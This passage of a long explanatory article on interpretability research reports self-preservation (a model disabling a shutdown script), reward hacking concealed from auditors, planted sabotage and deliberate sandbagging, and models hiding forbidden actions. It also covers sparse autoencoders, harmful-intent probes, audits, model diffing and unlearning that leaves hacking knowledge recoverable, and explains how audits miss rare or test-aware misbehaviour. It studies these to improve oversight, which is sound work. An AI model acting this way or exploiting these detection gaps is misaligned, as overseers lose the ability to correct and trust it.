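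In a medical example closer to practical use, Haiku had to suggest what to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen. It suggested asking about disturbed vision. The graph ran through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku asked about appetite instead, which would fit its second candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. A doctor could use an explanation like this, although Lindsey and colleagues warn that such explanations don't make the model safe to use without an expert.

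These experiments are less precise than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by much more than the features normally vary, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues removed a feature and compared the effect on another feature with the influence the graph predicted. They found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. However, the substitute's response to a change drifted further from the real model's with every layer, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

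The published examples are also a favourable selection, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found Haiku choosing a rhyme before it wrote the line in only about half of the poems they investigated. When the method works, an experienced person can see the overall picture in one to two hours, and experiments to confirm it take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, a thousand answers would take one person about a year of full-time work, and about 750 would still lack a satisfying explanation.

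### Why a head looks where it looks

Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why a head attended to an earlier token, only that it copied something from there. In the text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that Haiku wrote "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared before. It leaves out the interesting step, in which an induction head matches the two "Aunts". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it shows that Haiku copied the letter B but not how it picked B over A and C.

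In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this. If a head's query and key are each a sum of contributions from features, its score for a token splits into pairs:

(q₁ + q₂) × (k₁ + k₂) = q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂

The researchers can sort the pairs by size to see which ones attracted the head's attention. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Moving these features to another option changed Haiku's answer. Error terms prevented the researchers from tracing how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

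The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour first instead, and then compare it with the one in the question. The same heads checked "18+5=23", apparently without Haiku working out the sum. So a model that says an answer is correct may not have solved the problem itself.

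This version uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the links through MLP layers are no longer simple multiplications and may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also doesn't automatically show why an attention head ignored the other tokens.

### Replications and rival graphs

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so they have tested the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for this in May 2025. A joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, describes reproducing many of the original findings on small open models such as Gemma-2-2B. By then, people had made over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than Haiku's, and error terms frequently hid the important part of the mechanism.

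Other researchers had found that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the network that adds modulo 113 uses circles. The graphs of Haiku's addition contain tables of digits instead. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts may describe the same method in different terms, but they also raise the possibility that the transcoder broke a smooth structure into separate pieces. Each graph also covers only one calculation, such as 36 + 59, so researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how Haiku adds in general.

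A more basic worry is that cross-layer transcoders can skip steps, because their features write to many layers at once. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The original model may take the longer route, even though the shorter one is easier to read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training penalty on active features can favour the shortcut. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one of those explanations must be wrong or incomplete, even if both predict the output.

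Arora and colleagues get around this by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, which removes the prediction errors and the need to train a substitute. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated that training one for a model with nine billion weights takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip. They had also found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoder features for tracing circuits, so the choice of units is still open. By 2026, Neuronpedia offered graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which the attention layers are replaced as well as the MLP layers. These graphs list the features that made a head attend to a particular token.

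## Sparse autoencoders against simpler detectors at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the transcoders in Anthropic's graphs of Haiku. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models. But a much simpler tool did better than the autoencoders when the team tried them on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants to do harm.

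### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, often the residual stream at one layer, and rewrites it in two steps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for Gemma Scope, which amount to:

z = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes a list of feature activations z that is much longer than x, and sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. This gives x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize:

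loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, and the second penalizes using many features. Nobody specifies the features in advance. People or language models name them after training, usually by reading the text that activates them.

For example, suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: harmful intent, with direction (1, 0); cooking, with direction (0, 1); and chemistry, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, every threshold is 2.5, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

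| Prompt | x | Encoder totals (harm, cooking, chemistry) | Active feature | x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry question | (1.80, 2.40) | 1.80, 2.40, 3.00 | chemistry | (1.80, 2.40) | 0.100 |
| The same, with a trace of harmful intent | (2.00, 2.40) | 2.00, 2.40, 3.12 | chemistry | (1.87, 2.50) | 0.126 |

A perfect description of the second prompt needs two features and has a loss of 0.200, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by leaving out the harmful intent. A linear probe has no such penalty. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, it gives 0 for the first prompt and 0.16 for the second, which separates them. Applied to x̂ instead of x, the same probe gives 0 for both prompts.

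### Detecting harmful intent

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder finds. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind test, reasoned that good features should at least make some useful task easier. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts because they expected autoencoder features to help there. A linear probe has a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe that uses only a few readable features is less able to do this. The researchers thought harmful intent was probably a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. They therefore expected the autoencoder probe to do no better than a linear probe on familiar prompts, but possibly better on new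 kinds.

They tested this on a chat version of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They also put some dangerous requests inside harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 prompts in total.

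For the out-of-distribution test, they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including some that only looked harmful. The prompts came with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An autoencoder probe with around 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new kinds, where the researchers had hoped it would beat the linear probe.

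This was partly because the autoencoder discarded relevant information, as in the small example. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of x, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new kinds. If these are differences in AUC, the probe went from misranking about one pair of prompts in a thousand to about one in twenty.

The autoencoder did help reveal flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have relied on these differences too, so some of its success was due to the autoencoder.

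Smith and colleagues don't know exactly why their prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't give a short list of features that detects it. Or the concepts may be simple, but the autoencoder learned them badly. One known fault is absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on cases that a more specialized feature covers. For instance, a "weapons" feature might stay inactive on prompts about bombs because a "bombs" feature covers them, and a detector that relied on "weapons" would miss those prompts. The dictionary may also represent misleading shortcuts as well as it represents the real signal, so limiting a detector to a few features wouldn't keep it from relying on those shortcuts. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes, and in hindsight they aren't sure that even an ideal autoencoder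 should have beaten the simpler detectors.

This test wouldn't have changed the team's direction without similarly disappointing results from other groups in detecting concepts, steering models and removing dangerous knowledge. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field. It kept them as a tool for exploration and moved its research effort to other topics, such as models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

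### Other comparisons with simple methods

The broadest of the parallel tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covered 113 yes-or-no tasks. It measured whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard kinds of probe improved performance. For each task, the researchers chose the best method on one set of data and scored it on another, so that an autoencoder probe couldn't score best just because they had tried many. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as translations, ordinary logistic regression usually generalized better than autoencoder probes.

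The readable features helped explain one of the failures. To detect the phrase "living room", the autoencoder probe used eight features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the feature for living rooms, the AUC on altered prompts rose by 0.024. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard enough for a strong simple method.

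AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compares methods of detecting a named concept:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. So the dictionary usually had a fairly good feature, but its written descriptions were a poor guide to finding it. This matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to search a dictionary by name for something like deception. The problem at DeepMind was different, because researchers there chose features with labelled examples and still fell short.

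Other researchers have tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes scored 0.974 on a measure that penalizes both missed detections and false alarms, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the activations but found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least on data like these.

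### Improvements in 2026

Some later results are better for autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen returned to AxBench's other test, steering, in which researchers set a feature to a chosen value to make the model write about a topic. Autoencoders had done badly on that test too. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags that people had given their posts on the website Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", instead of relying on automatic descriptions. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature. With tags from several of the site's forums, steering worked about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of extra weights, but asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

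This strongly suggests that AxBench's labels and settings made the autoencoders look worse than they were. But relying on labelled examples removes part of their appeal, because an unsupervised dictionary was meant to avoid the need for labelled examples of every concept.

The gains for detection are smaller. The new designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier autoencoders on a standard benchmark but were only marginally better on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the encoder, which has to estimate the active features in a single step. The paper reports that solving for the active features separately on each input recovers features that autoencoders miss, and that linear probes also fail on new kinds of data when there are more features than dimensions.

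*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that many apparent disagreements come from different tasks and different standards of comparison. For example, information about a text's language helps a model answer in that language but interferes with a search engine that matches texts by meaning. In one test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

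### Detecting without explaining

A linear probe can detect a concept very well without explaining how the network represents it. In the small example, the direction for harmful intent was (1, 0), but the successful probe had weights of 0.8 and −0.6 because it had to cancel out the effect of chemistry. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a probe worked on film reviews even when the network's weights were random.

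A probe can therefore be trusted only on prompts like those in its tests, and its performance can collapse on others. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations to recognize malicious requests. The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate on familiar data, but one trained on a Gemma 3 model recognized none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Some of this drop could come from a badly placed cut-off, which wouldn't affect an AUC. But the classifiers had also mostly learned the phrasing of the requests. When the researchers changed requests such as "How to make a bomb" into harmless ones such as "How to make a bread", the classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions.

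DeepMind's training data included dangerous text inside harmless tasks, and the team had removed obvious formatting clues. The linear probe's near-perfect score is good evidence that linear probes can work well when their training data is carefully chosen, but it doesn't show that every linear probe would.

Readable directions may help here even without an autoencoder. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to make a probe trained on role-played deception detect other kinds. They split a Llama model's activations into 100 principal components, then had a language model describe each one and judge whether it was likely to matter in other settings. A probe that used only the 19 most promising components had an AUC of 0.881 on dishonest reports about insider trading, up from 0.706. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs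 badly, the AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. Choosing components with labelled examples of sandbagging gave 0.832, so selecting them by description gave only a small part of the possible gain. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found that deception takes too many forms for a single probe, and they recommended matching probes to specific threats.

### Simple methods first, or full understanding

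Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws a general strategy from the team's experience. The team had spent 2024 trying to lower its autoencoders' reconstruction error without learning whether this made them more useful. It now recommends choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models that stands in for a safety problem in future ones. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

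The team cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown had priority, the model always complied. Written reasoning can be misleading, as Haiku's was, but here the researchers tested the explanation by changing the prompt and didn't need to look inside the network.

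In the essay, the team still rates autoencoders highly for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features for names a model recognizes. It cites a study in which they were better at detecting personal information, except on English-only data. But the team thinks that nearly complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. It sees a network as some readable structure plus a long tail of messy rules, and argues that understanding the readable part is enough for many purposes. It also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector might pass every test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that lies strategically.

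Four days later, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a real debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions that programmers didn't know they had. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones. His immediate aim is only a readable model at the level of GPT-1, since researchers might learn from building it how to build a readable GPT-2.

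The disagreement is partly about how to measure progress. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious research by what it allows people to do. Gao wants stricter tests of the explanations themselves, such as replacing a model's activations with values predicted from their descriptions. Tigges and colleagues later did this with neurons. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, but he sees this as room for improvement.

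A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle, since a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Looking up only the relevant parts doesn't solve this, because the person would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere changes the answer. Another commenter defended the goal of full understanding, arguing that simple detectors are limited. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to hide what the detector was built to find. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead.

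DeepMind's evidence is more persuasive for deciding what to work on now, because simple methods have repeatedly won the direct comparisons. It has less bearing on Gao's argument about hidden behaviour, since every proxy task requires someone to know what to test.

### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott reject the ambitious goal more completely in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which many weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up neurons. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could,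 a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

They add that the field has a poor record. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. The essay also cites DeepMind's autoencoder result as evidence. It recommends working from the top down with representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

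The two later essays contain partial answers, although neither was written as a reply. Gao's debugger doesn't require an explanation that fits in a paragraph, because a programmer can use a debugger without memorizing the whole program. DeepMind distinguishes legible structure from messy rules, and accepts much of the complexity argument while holding that partial explanations can still be useful. The addition network shows that many weights can have a short description, but its task was so symmetrical that it gives little evidence of how far a language model could be compressed.

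The objection is hardest to answer for rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. Similarly, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved almost everything needed for familiar prompts but lost more on new ones. Working from the top down doesn't remove the problem, because a pattern that separates honest from dishonest statements on average can also fail on an unusual prompt, just as Wang and colleagues' classifiers failed when the harmful requests came from a different collection.

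## Auditing a model trained to hide an objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the automatic judge that scores its answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

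With only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. The experiment is hard to repeat, because expert auditors are scarce and a team that has learned the answer can't take part again.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic therefore built to play the same game. The agents could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an agent using interpretability tools found signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 percent of the time, often failing because it stuck with its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning,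 were both key to winning. These rates may be too favourable because the researchers had developed the agents on this same game.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so it matters whether auditors can succeed without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that auditors sometimes can, using a tool that translates activations into text.

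### Fifty-six models instead of one

To compare auditing tools more reliably, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to some copies through example conversations and to others through 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, by one of two methods, the stricter of which also penalized admissions directly. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before the training against admissions, models taught from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts. The stricter method lowered this to about 2 percent.

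Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
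| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Internal access helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against admitting their behaviour. On these models, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. One of the five, honesty steering, scored 11 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51 percent. Having the model continue plain text revealed the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on the same models. On models with the stricter training, the internal tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 points.

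Extra information can mislead an auditor and make it perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often produced confessions of faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They were most useful on a model with a bias against AI regulation, where the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 when autoencoder features were added. The features pointed to AI governance, so the auditor knew what to ask about. On the same model, the auditor succeeded 14 times with another internal tool and 15 times with two of the tools without internal access. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same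 evidence.

These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and an auditor was not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. Someone deciding whether to release a model would also need to know how often the auditor flags a harmless one.

### Comparing a model with its original

When a programmer updates a large program, reviewers read only the lines that changed. Anthropic uses this comparison to explain model diffing, in which researchers look for the differences between two versions of a neural network. If someone has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose, the auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones. For one weight matrix, the difference splits into simple parts:

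W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in its input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the first and strongest part, which isolates planted behaviours because fine-tuning concentrates its effects there.

The paper's second method needs only the two models' scores for possible next tokens and amplifies the differences between them. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a revealing word from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. Someone who samples 20 answers has only an 18 percent chance of seeing the word, but the hundredfold increase stands out when the two models' scores are compared directly.

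In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They gave an auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, 68 fine-tuned models without telling it what anyone had trained them to do. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were controls. The auditor examined each model three times with each set of tools. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives the results for the 58:

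| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest direction of the fine-tuning change | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

Internal access helped much more here than in *AuditBench*, probably in part because the auditor had the original model to compare with. The auditor was also newer and stronger. Steering accounted for 21 points of the improvement and neuron readings for 14.

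One model would talk about Israeli food only once the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. The trigger was similar to neuron D's in the Colosseum example, but here the auditor found it without being told to look for a year. This is good evidence that internal tools can sometimes reveal behaviour that no ordinary test would.

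The neuron readings seem to work because fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons that already had a role in the original model. A neuron that promoted words about food before fine-tuning probably still does, and the auditor only has to notice that it has become more active or gained new inputs. Auditors need the original model for this comparison, and a company that sells access to a finished model may not provide it.

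### Knowledge that remains after "unlearning"

Shone and Dunlap also used the comparison to check unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested 23 models that other people had trained to forget material about hacking. The usual check is a multiple-choice exam, in this case 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Some of the models scored close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

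The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning. The training had lowered the exam score but left much of the knowledge in place.

Examining the neurons helped show how this happened. In the models that did best on the ordinary exam, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the rest of the computation. Four other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by strengthening neurons that were active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

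The researchers partly reversed the effect. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

Tests from the outside support the same conclusion. 凤凰网 recounts a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts. The models' accuracy recovered to 88 percent of its original level on other facts that could not be deduced from the first set. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* that changing the questions and using strategic prompts could reveal supposedly forgotten information. The researchers recovered it in up to 84.3 percent of tests,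 according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

Suppressing dangerous answers is still useful when people can reach a model only through a chat window, but it protects much less once anyone can download the weights and retrain them. The results also do not show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, since a third kind of test might have recovered it.

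### What a clean audit is worth

A low exam score after unlearning suggests that the knowledge is gone, but for most of these models that was misleading. Audits for hidden objectives have the same problem. Finding a planted objective shows that the tools can work, but an auditor who finds nothing in a new model can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or the tools missed it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the audit would catch a real problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance beforehand that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches a fraction d of hidden objectives, the chance that one remains after a clean result is:

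0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Detection rate, d | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Auditor with neuron readings | 2.7% |
| 58% | Best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 22% | Average tool on the hardest *AuditBench* models | 8.0% |

So a clean audit should raise our confidence somewhat, but hardly at all in the last row. All three rates come from planted behaviours. Nobody knows the rate for the objectives a new model might really have, so we don't know which row applies.

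In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless versions. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

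The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing thousands of conversations. For instance, if ten of 2,100 conversations score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Both harmless models also misbehaved more than ordinary Claude models do, which made the averages harder to tell apart.

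Nobody had trained these saboteurs to avoid detection. Rarer behaviour would be much harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, then 2,100 random conversations have a 19 percent chance of including an example. An auditor can do better by choosing conversations deliberately, but has to guess where the problem lies. Treutlein and colleagues add that some sabotage might never produce a damning conversation. A model could make its work slightly worse in ways that look like honest mistakes, and an auditor would then have to compare its average performance with what it is capable of.

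That comparison is difficult too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models that deliberately performed badly imitated weaker models, so auditors couldn't detect them from their behavior alone. Probes of the models' activations looked promising, but the auditors didn't trust the results because they had trouble interpreting and checking them. Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the models' full performance. This suggests that auditors can sometimes remove a problem that they can't reliably detect.

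### Planted objectives and ones that arise unprompted

Researchers plant objectives so that they know the right answer when they score an audit, but the planting may make the audit too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences were readable even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding them to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. A tool that succeeds on such a model may be detecting recent training on a narrow subject, and a model whose objective developed gradually might not have had such training.

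An objective that arises during a model's main training would also be harder to find by comparing an earlier version of the model with the finished one, because the differences would include everything else the model learned in between. This is less of a problem for an objective that someone adds through a small later change, such as a backdoor in a model that people download and adapt.

The way researchers plant an objective also affects how easily auditors can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on invented documents from Marks and colleagues, and models trained this way were the easiest to audit. The success of three out of four teams in 2025 may therefore be weak evidence about objectives that a model acquires by other means. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against admissions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than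 2.1 points.

In other respects, planted objectives may be harder to find than unplanned ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to admit their behaviour, while a model with an unplanned quirk might not have had such training. Anthropic's auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted, such as the "spiritual bliss" state that some conversations with Claude 4 drifted into. This shows that the tools aren't limited to artificial cases, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from it without a list of everything there was to find.

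Treutlein and colleagues worry most about abilities their saboteurs lacked, such as recognizing a test. A model that behaved well whenever it noticed an audit could pass any number of test conversations and still cause harm in use. They suggest training saboteurs that can recognize tests, and ones that hide their intentions, to see whether the same audit would still catch them.

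## Reading activations in models that are in use

Developers have also begun to read the activations of released models while people use them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that this work had become a priority at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to take neural networks apart and describe how all the pieces interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

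One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Another is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out any steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company increasingly has to explain why its models misbehave.

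Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers them useful for catching problems that someone reading the model's output would miss, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalize, but it no longer puts most of its effort into a nearly complete account of how a model works, which would probably be needed to rule out hidden behaviour. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

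### The J-lens

The simplest of the new tools is the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to put neurons' outputs into words. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. The lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later.

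An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output weights directly to the middle layers. This assumes that all layers represent things in the same way, and in early layers the result is unreadable. The J-lens corrects for the changes between layers:

1. Run the model on a thousand prompts that resemble its training text.
2. For each prompt, calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
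3. Average these tables into a single matrix, J_ℓ, for the layer.
4. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ and treat the result as if it were the final stream.
5. Use the model's own output weights, W_U, to turn this into a score for every token, and read the words at the top.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, tokens t and later tokens t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

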